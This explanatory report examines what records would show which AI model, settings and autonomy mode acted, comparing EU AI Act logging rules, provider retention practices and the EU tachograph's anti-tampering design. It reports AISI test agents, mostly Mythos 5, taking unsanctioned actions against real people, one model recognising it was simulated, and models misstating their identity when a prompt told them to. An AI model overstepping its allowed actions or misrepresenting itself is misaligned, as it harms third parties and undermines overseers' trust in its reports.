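# Tamper-resistant records of which AI model and mode was running

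## What would a record of the AI that acted have to show?

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. Running the model on a computer to produce an output is called inference. Companies now connect models to software tools so that they can also take actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or moving money. A model connected in this way is called an agent. When an agent does harm, a regulator or a court will want to establish which model ran, under what settings, and how far it was acting without a person's approval.

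Road transport uses recording devices to meet a similar need. EU law requires heavy vehicles to have a tachograph, which records driving and rest times. US law requires an electronic logging device, which takes truck drivers' hours from engine data. Drivers and hauliers sometimes have reason to change these records. AI records have the same problem, because the record keeper, meaning the party that holds the record and could gain by changing it, is often the company whose conduct is in question.

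In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. A developer trained the model, and a cloud company hosts it and sells access. As the deployer, the bank wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the payment system. At 14:03 the agent sends a payment to the wrong account. The regulator asks which weights ran, at what precision, with what system prompt and tools, and whether human approval was on. The bank can't answer these questions from the product name on its contract and monthly bill.

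### What a product name leaves open

A model version is a particular set of weights. The version alone does not determine the output, because the model only scores candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word), and separate software then picks one according to several settings. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the top candidate. Top-k and top-p discard unlikely candidates before the random draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely candidates, while top-p keeps just enough of them to reach a given total probability. The seed is the starting number for the random draw.

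Suppose the bank's model is copying an account number and gives the right digit a probability of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05. With the same weights and prompt, the agent writes the right digit every time at temperature zero but gets it wrong one time in twenty at temperature 1. Setting top-p to 0.9 at temperature 1 prevents these errors, because the right digit alone passes the threshold.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a provider ran a model correctly, lists what an outsider would have to know about an inference process: the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the temperature, top-p and top-k, and the seed. The outsider would also have to know the input, which for an agent includes the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of every exchange) and the results its tools return.

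Providers can change nearly all of this while keeping the same model name. They update models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that tracked how ChatGPT's abilities drifted over time. Providers also quantize models, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and money, which changes the outputs slightly. A model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits. Providers can also reroute requests. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends requests to another variant because the requested one is overloaded, and one that bills for a large model but serves a small one. Either is model substitution if the customer does not know about it.

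Providers can also reroute requests as a matter of policy. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Such a notice is useful to the user, but it matters to the bank's regulator only if someone stored it with the request.

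An agent's description of itself is poor evidence of which model was running. Cai and colleagues asked several open models to identify themselves. The models could usually name their family and developer, but direct questions about their size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time, and many answers were refusals or invented figures. When a system prompt told other companies' models to present themselves as Meta's LLaMA, they generally did, though some occasionally contradicted it. Statistical tests are a better way to detect substituted models.

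The best-documented example of one name covering many behaviours is Kimi K2. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, publishes the weights, so any vendor can download them and sell access. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot said that performance was inconsistent across vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. The company mainly compared tool calling, the step at which a model sends a request to other software, and at which the bank's agent would order a payment. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference service, though they describe the underlying statistics as coarse.

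A low score does not show what a vendor did differently. Moonshot also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to Kimi K2 itself, though it points to an outside evaluation by Andon Labs that also favoured Moonshot's service. Its later account, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), attributes many of the odd benchmark results that users reported to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot therefore began to enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model ran in its "thinking" mode. Subtler differences remained, and tests of various infrastructure providers found that they were widespread.

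Even the chat template, a small text file that turns a conversation into the single stream of text a model reads, can matter. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post by the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, advises users to choose copies of Kimi K2 with templates from after a particular correction. Two vendors could therefore have identical weights but different templates.

### The fields, and who holds them

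The regulator's last question is about the agent's autonomy mode, meaning how far it may act without a person's approval at a given moment. The bank might have a clerk approve every payment, only payments above some limit, or none. That setting is in the bank's own software, and the model's weights are the same in every mode, so examining the model could not show which mode the agent was in.

Put together, a sufficient record of the 14:03 payment would need roughly the following.

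| Field | What it settles in the bank's case | Who holds it at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which weights ran | Developer; host, if it loads the file |
| Precision, serving software, chat template | Whether the host ran a quantized or otherwise altered copy | Host |
| Route | Which server and which model answered this request | Host |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k, seed | How much chance entered the choice of each digit | Bank for what it requested; host for what it applied |
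| System prompt | What standing instructions the agent had | Bank; host or developer for any text they added |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent was able to do, and up to what amount | Bank |
| Inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results | Which invoice the agent read and what it ordered | Bank; host, for as long as it keeps copies |
| Autonomy mode and approvals | Whether approval was on, who gave it, and what that person saw | Bank |
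| Time and request identifier | Which of the host's entries belongs to this payment | Bank and host, each by its own clock |

The right-hand column poses a problem because no single party can fill in the table. The bank knows what it asked for and the host knows what it ran, but the two can differ without either party noticing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, treats this separation of roles as a central difference from the governance of training, where one developer usually controls the whole process. Its list of threats includes a deployer that lies about which model it is running and a third party that retrains a model after its release. That third party would be another holder to add to the table.

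An earlier proposal by Heim and colleagues, which Ansari takes up, would have computing providers keep the records. They are well placed to fill in the rows on precision and routing. But Ansari points out that record-keeping is harder for inference than for training, because a host receives a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by programs, while training involves a few large customers with long jobs. A host also cannot see the bank's approval switch.

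In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The incident was unusually easy to investigate because AISI had set up the test and so held almost every field in the table itself. UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives the number of runs (122, across seven models), the number for each of the two models involved (43 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol), and the most important settings (internet access was on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off). Staff reviewed all the runs using automated scans and expert reading. They attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found that AISI's own task prompt had contained errors in some runs.

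The transcripts then allowed a kind of replay. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the transcript of the most serious run and summarised the model's earlier work at points just before key events, using the same process as the original test. They changed particular facts in the summary and let the model continue from there, which let them measure which pieces of information altered its behaviour. A separate program without internet access simulated the tools' responses, so nothing reached the outside world. This method restaged the situation without repeating the original computation. The team left one newer model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this part of the work because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation.

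AISI also arranged to share the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation group, so that someone other than the record keeper could review them. But a tester who requests a model by name still relies on the developer for the information in the top row of the table.

On 28 February 2026, during the war in Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon was using a platform that ran Anthropic's model Claude to help choose and strike targets. More than three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said that the use had not breached the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. An Amnesty International USA press release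 that month quoted him as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude."

That statement is about the autonomy mode, and it comes from the head of a company that could not say what its model had done. He may well be right, but the Pentagon would have the evidence, and it had not released its investigation by then. People outside could not tell whether a usable record existed and was being withheld or whether nobody had made one.

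### What a hash and a signature can establish

Almost every proposal for better records involves two tools from cryptography. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A common type has 64 characters whether the file is a one-line note or 810 gigabytes of weights. Anyone who runs the same calculation on the same file gets the same characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Constructing a second file that matches a given hash is impractical. If the developer publishes the hash of a model version and the host's record for 14:03 contains the same hash, both refer to the same weights. A quantized copy would have a different hash, no matter how similar its answers were.

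A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the host signs its entry for the 14:03 request, the regulator can confirm that the entry was signed with the host's key and that nobody has changed it since.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows that an entry is true. A host can load one model and sign a statement naming another. A bank that signs its own log can also edit the log and sign it again, and the new version will pass every check. The edit is detectable only if someone outside the bank already has the old hash or signed entry. A record is tamper-evident if others can detect a change to it, and tamper-resistant if the change is also hard to make.

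### False, altered or missing

A record can be false when written, altered later, or missing because nobody made it. Each problem needs a different remedy, and signatures help mainly against alteration.

An entry can be false without anyone being dishonest. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults that degraded the answers of several Claude models between August and early September 2025. One was a routing error, which on 5 August began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's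 follow-up messages to the same place.

On 25 August, a faulty configuration on one type of chip began inserting Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. Then a rewrite of the sampling code, meant to fix a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable token. In the bank's case, that token could be the correct digit.

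The product names stayed the same throughout, so a customer's log from those weeks would show "Claude Sonnet 4" for both misrouted and correctly routed requests. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, because the early complaints looked like ordinary grumbling and its own evaluations missed the decline. The compiler bug came and went depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Since Anthropic needed weeks to work out what its own servers had been doing, its log for 14:03 would have contained the intended configuration, entered in good faith. In the postmortem, Anthropic also states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers had no serving records of their own to check this against.

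Declared settings can be wrong in more dangerous ways. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anyone reconstructing those runs from the system prompt would have got the most important setting wrong. Anthropic scanned saved transcripts for traces such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents again but no others as severe. This is a reason to keep a record of what the agent did alongside the list of its intended settings. The main proposal for dealing with a host that deliberately misreports is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software was loaded on it.

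A keeper alters a record after the event, when it knows how damaging the record will be. At 14:03 nobody at the bank has a reason to misstate the approval switch. By 16:00 the money is gone, the regulator is calling, and changing "off" to "on" could shift the blame from the bank's controls to one clerk. The remedy is to store a hash of each entry where the bank can't change it, before anybody knows which entries will matter.

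A missing record is the hardest to deal with because there is nothing to examine, which is largely why there are legal duties to keep logs. But records can also be missing for a good reason. Anthropic's privacy controls restricted when its engineers could look at users' conversations, which protected the users but slowed the search for the three faults. A bank's customers would have a similar privacy interest in the bank keeping records only briefly.

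Some details missing from a record can be recovered later. A developer can hash archived weights years afterwards, and a bank that keeps every version of its system prompt can look up the one in force that day. But the approval switch's position is a temporary state of the bank's software, so if the software did not record it at 14:03, the regulator has only the recollections of the bank's staff.

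## What must be logged today, and for how long?

The EU's AI Act will require companies to log what certain AI systems do, starting in December 2027. California and New York have laws for developers of the most capable models, but these cover safety plans and incidents, not individual requests. For now, which records of an AI agent's actions survive depends mostly on the default settings and contracts of the companies that serve the models.

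### The AI Act's logging rules

The Act's logging duties cover "high-risk" systems. Some are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I of the Act). Others have a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a person is creditworthy. Paying a supplier's invoice is not on that list, so the rules probably would not cover the agent that misdirected the 14:03 payment. If the bank used the same agent to decide on loans to individuals, the rules would cover it.

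Most of the duties fall on a system's provider, which in the Act means the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a loan agent on someone else's model is probably both provider and deployer.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after release, and to the deployer's supervision of it. The provider decides which events to record, and aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a practical guide to the Act, advises basing that decision on the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

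Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. In the copy published by DATUREX (2024), a German data-protection consultancy, the list consists of the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, but does not include the model version.

Annex IV of the Act does require the technical documentation of a high-risk system to give the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, and the provider must keep that documentation for ten years. But the documentation describes the system as the provider released it. Article 12 does not require the log entry for a particular loan decision to refer to a version in the documentation, and if the system is built on a rented model, the "version of the system" need not identify the model's weights.

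Article 12 also omits settings such as temperature and precision, as well as the autonomy mode. The rules for automated cars, by contrast, require a record of whether the automation was on. Article 12's nearest equivalent is the duty to name the people who verified a biometric match. A provider could decide that approvals are "relevant" events and log them, which would be sensible for a loan agent, but another provider could reasonably decide otherwise.

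The logging articles also do not protect the record from whoever keeps it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but a bank altering its own log is not a third party. The Act provides for fines for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information. These fines may deter false entries, but they do not help anyone detect them.

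### Six months, for whoever controls the log

Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise (Springlex, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, 2024, a copy of the Official Journal text). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so a bank might have to keep them longer.

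Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control, and the bank does not control the host's serving records. The host is neither the provider nor the deployer of the bank's loan agent, so neither article obliges it to keep anything. Article 25(4) partly makes up for this by requiring a written agreement in which the supplier of a model or service specifies the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The bank could use that agreement to obtain the host's records, but it might not think to ask for the precision of the weights, since Article 12 doesn't require the bank to log it.

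### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The regulation did not change the wording of those three articles. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies to check compliance as the reasons for the postponement.

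A system already on the market or in service by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppose the bank launches its loan agent in November 2027 and the developer replaces the underlying model the following spring. The logging duty begins only if that replacement counts as a significant change in design. Otherwise, the agent can run for years with no duty to keep logs. To decide whether the duty applies, a regulator would first need to know that the model had changed, which a log of model versions would have shown.

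The regulation also lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products whose own laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits. For machinery, it must write the AI requirements into the machinery rules.

### After a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to protecting evidence, but it protects the system rather than the log, so a bank that left its agent untouched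 and let the host's records expire would not obviously have breached it.

The postponement does not mention Article 73, which falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The article has little practical effect yet, because it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed.

The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, more direct power over records. The Office now supervises most systems in which the same company supplies both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, such as a developer's own chatbot. The Office receives reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems of this kind. It can order a company to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary, inspect premises, and copy and seal records. It can also impose penalty payments of up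 to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day that the company refuses, for example, to submit to an inspection.

A retention order can preserve only logs that still exist when the company receives it. The Office has five years from an infringement to use its enforcement powers, but logs need to be kept for only six months. For most of those five years, a company could already have lawfully deleted its logs. A national authority, not the Office, would supervise the bank's agent, because the bank built it on another company's model.

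### The logging standards

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. They are voluntary, but once the Commission cites a European standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced the first standard for the Act, which covers quality management, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Two separate standards on logging are in draft.

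The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, describes logging for AI systems in general. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, also lists it as a final draft. In the version that went to a vote in November 2025, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a log can contain a wide range of data: inputs, outputs, errors, snapshots of the system's state, and decisions such as "approving a transaction". An entry can consist of a timestamp, a label for the component that produced it, an event code, the data itself and a severity rating.

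In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" only a possibility. Under the 2025 draft, logging "can" include checks that nobody has tampered with the data, and entries "should" have timestamps, but an organisation "shall" identify its own requirements for integrity and confidentiality. So one organisation might conclude that it needs logs that reveal rewriting, and another that a password is enough.

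The draft defines some useful terms for the autonomy mode. A controller is an authorised human or other external agent, and a transfer of control is the handover from one controller to another. The technical documentation must specify any interaction with human controllers, justify the accuracy of the timestamps, and explain how the system reacts to failures, such as the log running out of memory. An investigator could learn from this documentation how approvals were supposed to work at the bank, but not whether the switch was on at 14:03.

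The European draft, *prEN 18229-1*, builds on the international one and deals with Article 12 directly. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, submitted it for comment in May 2026 and lists May 2027 as its publication date. Its definition of traceability goes further than the Act. The logs should let an authority or provider reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market". That seems hard to do without some record of the version that ran.

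If a system could cause irreversible harm, this draft also requires its logs to last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months. "Harm" here means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those, so money sent to the wrong account would usually not qualify.

Both drafts could still change. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final formal vote on AI standards that do well in the comment round and leave the comments for the next version. A weakness that a reviewer noticed in 2026 could therefore remain in the first edition that companies follow.

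### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the largest companies must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties but allows 72 hours for incident reports. On the timetable agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025, it takes effect in January 2027.

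Neither law requires a log of individual requests. A Californian incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not have to include the model version or settings. A misdirected payment would also fall far below the thresholds, since California defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

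The published reports would still help a little, because they show which frontier models a developer had released by a given date. SB 53 also requires a developer that redacts its published documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. That is ten times the AI Act's minimum for logs, but the requirement covers what the developer wrote about a model, not records of what the model did.

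### What the companies keep

Ansari compared the May 2026 documentation of four companies that sell access to models. All four bill by the token, so they return a token count with each response. The counts list "reasoning" tokens, which a model produces before answering, separately from the text it reads and writes. A reasoning count above zero shows an investigator that the model's thinking mode was on, but two different sets of weights can produce the same count.

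Beyond billing, practice varies:

| Company | Records described in its documentation | Retention or storage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs; audit logs for a customer's administrators | 30 days by default for abuse monitoring; customers can opt for less |
| Google (Vertex AI) | Administrative logs, always on; data-access logs, which need separate activation; abuse-monitoring logs | 90 days for standard abuse monitoring; 60 days for certain powerful models |
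| AWS (Bedrock) | Caller's identity; audit logs in its CloudTrail service | Available through the customer's CloudTrail interface |
| Anthropic | Token counts; a choice of US or global processing; identity documents in some circumstances | Token counts go back to the customer with each response |

Google's 60-day tier applies to designated models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, in contexts where the same ability could be used for good or harm. Anthropic also holds several security certifications, but these concern the company's controls in general, and the bank could not learn from them whether the record of its 14:03 request still exists.

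The company that serves the model keeps its own abuse-monitoring logs to find customers who break its rules. The bank's administrators can see audit logs for their own account. For models that Google hosts on behalf of other developers, a customer can also save full requests and responses to its own database table, but only if it sends its requests to a specific region. That table would be excellent evidence of what the agent read and ordered, but the bank would hold it.

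Ansari notes that the location in these logs shows where a service admitted and routed a request, but that the logs do not identify the hardware that processed it.

Ansari rates account identification and request tracing as "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major company already sells the necessary technology. The rating doesn't measure how well the mechanism withstands a dishonest party. Ansari considered the mechanism relevant to six kinds of adversary and found it adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two. The favourable ratings throughout the survey assume that the deployer cooperates.

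### Short retention or long?

With OpenAI's approval, customers can have their content excluded from its abuse-monitoring logs. Under a stricter option called zero data retention, OpenAI also stops storing responses for later retrieval. A bank has good reason to want this, because invoices contain names, account numbers and prices, and a thief could steal any extra copy or a court could demand it.

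EU data-protection law also limits retention, since it requires companies to keep personal data no longer than its purpose needs. Ansari, drawing on work by Bernabei and colleagues, argues that monitoring each request intrudes on users far more directly than monitoring a training run, and that the law for doing so is less developed than the technology. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Requiring companies to keep every such exchange for years would expose many people for the sake of a few regulatory investigations.

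Harm often comes to light late, which makes it hard to investigate. Suppose the supplier in the bank's case notices the missing payment only after 75 days. OpenAI's default logs would have expired 45 days earlier, and Google's 60-day logs 15 days earlier. Google's standard logs would have 15 days left, which might not be enough time for a regulator to learn of the case and request them. With zero retention, there would have been nothing to request even on the first day, and the bank's own log would be the only full account of the exchange. Zero retention protects the bank's customers, but it also removes the copy that anyone could use to check the bank's log.

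The privacy objection is strongest for prompts, answers and the results of tool calls. The model version, numerical precision and temperature reveal almost nothing about a customer and take up very little space. The state of the approval switch is nearly as harmless, although the name of the clerk who approved a payment is personal data. A company could therefore delete the conversation after a month and keep the technical fields for years. An investigator would then know which model ran and whether approval was on, but would still need the invoice to work out why the agent chose the wrong account.

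## How does the EU tachograph resist falsification, and how has it been falsified?

The AI Act leaves each company to decide how well to protect its own logs, whereas EU law on trucks prescribes the recording device, who may install and read it, and how it must secure its data. Some drivers and hauliers have falsified the records anyway, and the EU has redesigned the device several times in response.

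The tachograph exists to enforce limits on driving time. According to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), a driver may normally drive for nine hours a day and 56 a week, must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours, and needs 11 hours of rest a day. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) put staff at 30–40% of a transport firm's operating costs. A firm that ignores the limits can therefore undercut its competitors. Drivers may also falsify records so that they can get home instead of spending another night in the cab.

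### A chain of trust

A digital tachograph has a motion sensor on the gearbox, which sends electrical pulses as the truck moves, and a vehicle unit in the cab, which converts the pulses into speed and distance. The unit can store about a year of activity. Drivers must also insert a personal smartcard before setting off. According to the European Commission's *Tachograph* page, the card keeps at least 56 days of that driver's record.

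Suppose a driver has driven for 11 hours and wants the record to show nine. Interfering with the sensor should leave a trace, because a workshop has sealed it in place and an inspector can check for a broken seal. Altering the pulses in the cable should fail, because the sensor encrypts them with a secret key it shares with the vehicle unit.

*Monitoring and Metering* (2020), a textbook chapter by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes one way the sensor and the unit can come to share a key. A new unit takes its key from the first sensor that sends it one, and afterwards works only with that sensor. Replacing the sensor requires a workshop's smartcard, and the unit should log each replacement permanently. In one model, however, a replacement had the same code as a power cut, so an inspector reading the log could not tell which had happened.

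The driver might instead do the last two hours in another truck, but the personal card carries the running total from one vehicle to the next. If the driver leaves the card out, the unit records that the truck was moving without a valid card.

Calibration is another weak point. The unit uses the truck's wheel size to convert pulses into kilometres, and a wrong setting can make every journey look shorter or slower. Only someone with a workshop card can change the setting. Police and inspectors read the unit with control cards, and a digital signature would reveal later changes to the data they download. But the European Commission pointed out that once someone discloses a key, nobody can trust the data it certifies.

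An authority must approve each tachograph model before it is sold, whereas makers of US electronic logging devices certify their own. The British minister Glenda Jackson said in a written answer in Hansard (1998) that the government had secured an amendment to strengthen the approval process. Approval would require tests showing that the system could resist attempts to alter drivers' hours, and the testers would have to know the latest tampering techniques. Approval covers only the design, so workshops also inspect individual devices in use.

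The workshop is therefore involved in almost every stage. It fits the seal, pairs the sensor, sets the calibration and carries out the inspection. The Commission's assessment concluded that it was "not possible to have security without trusted workshops."

### From paper charts to satellite positions

Before digital tachographs, analogue ones traced speed, distance and the driver's activity on a waxed paper disc. The dates below for later generations come from *Efficient and harmonised enforcement of Mobility Package 1*, a guide for inspectors by CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants.

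| Generation | Compulsory in new vehicles from | Main changes | Weakness addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, version 1 | 1 May 2006 | Electronic memory, personal cards, encrypted sensor data | Forged, swapped or missing charts; altered pulses |
| Digital, versions 2 and 3 | October 2011 and October 2012 | Better-protected sensor; then a second, independent source of motion data | Interference with the sensor |
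| Smart, version 1 | 15 June 2019 | Satellite positions, short-range radio, new cryptography, better seals | Missing locations, ageing encryption, forged seals, slow roadside checks |
| Smart, version 2 | 21 August 2023 | Authenticated satellite signals, automatic record of border crossings, positions at loading and unloading | Counterfeit satellite signals; gaps in the record of cross-border work |

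Most of the changes in the 2019 version address problems raised in the 2011 assessment. At that time, seals did not have to meet any minimum European standard. Some were easy to forge, and fakes were sold online. Parts of the encryption no longer met the strength required for the EU's own security certification, and the law provided no way to replace old methods as code-breaking improved.

Inspectors also lost information when tachographs changed from paper to digital. Drivers used to write on the paper chart where their day began and ended. The first digital units recorded only the country, which the Commission called "practically useless" for enforcement. The smart tachograph records the truck's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving.

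Satellite positions also help detect false readings from the motion sensor, which encryption cannot do. Encryption protects the pulses only after they leave the sensor, so false readings can still arrive at the unit correctly encrypted. In 2009 the EU banned devices designed to alter the data, including before encryption, and required a second source of motion data. In a smart tachograph, that source is the satellite receiver. If the sensor reports that the truck is stationary while the satellite positions keep changing, the unit can record a conflict.

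The satellite signal can also be faked. Anderson notes that jamming was once done by governments, but that cheap software-controlled radios were starting to let others do it, and to carry out more sophisticated deception. Europe's Galileo satellites were meant to solve this with a service called OSNMA, which lets a receiver check that a signal is authentic. The service was not operational when the second version of the smart tachograph became compulsory in August 2023, so the first units were installed in trucks without it and a workshop would have to upgrade them later.

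The new version at least makes this gap visible. Each record of a border crossing includes the position, its estimated accuracy and a flag showing whether the unit could authenticate it, so an inspector can judge how far to trust the entry.

The EU required vehicles already used in international transport to replace older tachographs with the second smart version. Those with an analogue or first-generation digital tachograph had until 31 December 2024, and those with the first smart version had until 18 August 2025. Since 1 July 2026, vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes that carry goods abroad for payment have also needed the second smart version, regardless of registration date. Trucks that stay within one country can keep older equipment.

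Old and new parts also had to work together during the transition. A driver with a first-generation card can use a smart tachograph, and a new card works in an old unit. This spared the EU from replacing every card at once, but it prolonged the use of the weaker cards. First-generation workshop cards, however, cannot calibrate a smart unit. They were valid for only a year, so workshops should no longer be using any.

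### Choosing which trucks to stop

In 2011, an officer needed one to five minutes to download a driver's card and 15 minutes to an hour to download the vehicle unit. The unit holds more data and offers a better chance of finding fraud, but officers often checked only the card because of the delay. Many of the trucks they stopped were complying with the rules.

Smart tachographs can send a short report by radio to a roadside officer while the truck is moving. The Commission's Joint Research Centre hired a manufacturer, Q-FREE, to build a prototype, and *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph* (2017) reports that it worked in tests.

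The first smart version sends 19 items, including the number plate and the time. Several are warnings that someone drove without a valid card, that someone inserted a card while the truck was moving, or that the motion sources conflicted. Others include the number of power interruptions in the past ten days, the start time of the latest "security breach attempt", and the last two calibrations. The second version adds six more, mostly driving times, along with the time of the last authenticated position.

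A warning is a reason to stop a truck and investigate, but it does not prove an offence, since a power interruption, for example, can have an innocent cause. A report with no warnings is even weaker evidence that the driver complied, because someone may have fed the device false data, and a valid card produces a normal record whoever uses it.

The radio was also of limited use at first because many officers could not receive its signal. New trucks had to transmit from June 2019, but enforcement authorities had until August 2024 to get readers. An officer also needs a second-generation control card to decode the report.

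### Anderson's forecast

In 1998 the British transport department paid Anderson to work out what might go wrong with the planned digital system. In *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, Anderson called the system "extremely vulnerable to the wholesale forgery of smartcards" and warned of a large-scale breakdown in control.

He started from a British survey of 1,060 convictions, 854 of drivers and 206 of operators. In about 70% of them, the offenders had exploited the procedures around the equipment, for instance by misstating who had driven which truck, without tampering with the equipment itself. About a quarter of the drivers' convictions, and a fifth of the operators', involved interference with the sensor, its cable or the power supply. Most of the remaining convictions involved tampering with the instrument itself. A more secure device would therefore do little to prevent the most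 common frauds.

Newer equipment was not always more secure. When tachographs moved from mechanical to electronic sensing, convictions for tampering with the supply to the instrument rose tenfold.

Anderson expected paper and digital devices to coexist for perhaps 15 years, during which a company running both could show inspectors two sets of records that were hard to reconcile. This was a good estimate. In 2021–22, more than 15 years after digital devices became compulsory in new trucks, 12% of the vehicles inspectors checked at the roadside still had paper charts.

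He was also right that digital records would lose detail. An experienced inspector could often see that something was wrong with a paper trace even when it showed no obvious offence. Digital records would show either a violation or nothing, and would not include where a journey had started. The Commission acknowledged the location problem in 2011, and the EU corrected it in 2019, 21 years after his warning.

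Anderson's prediction about forged cards was less accurate. The prototypes appeared to rely on secrets shared across the whole system, so he feared that criminals who broke into one card could forge any number of others. In 2011 the Commission still described weak encryption as a future danger, and the card fraud it reported mainly involved genuine cards used by people they had not been issued to.

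Part of the explanation may be that the EU changed the design. Anderson assessed prototypes in which each manufacturer decided how to protect the sensor's pulses, but the final rules made encryption compulsory. The launch was also delayed from 2000 to 2006. His worst case, in which many hundreds of people died before the authorities regained control, assumed that the EU would introduce the technology as proposed.

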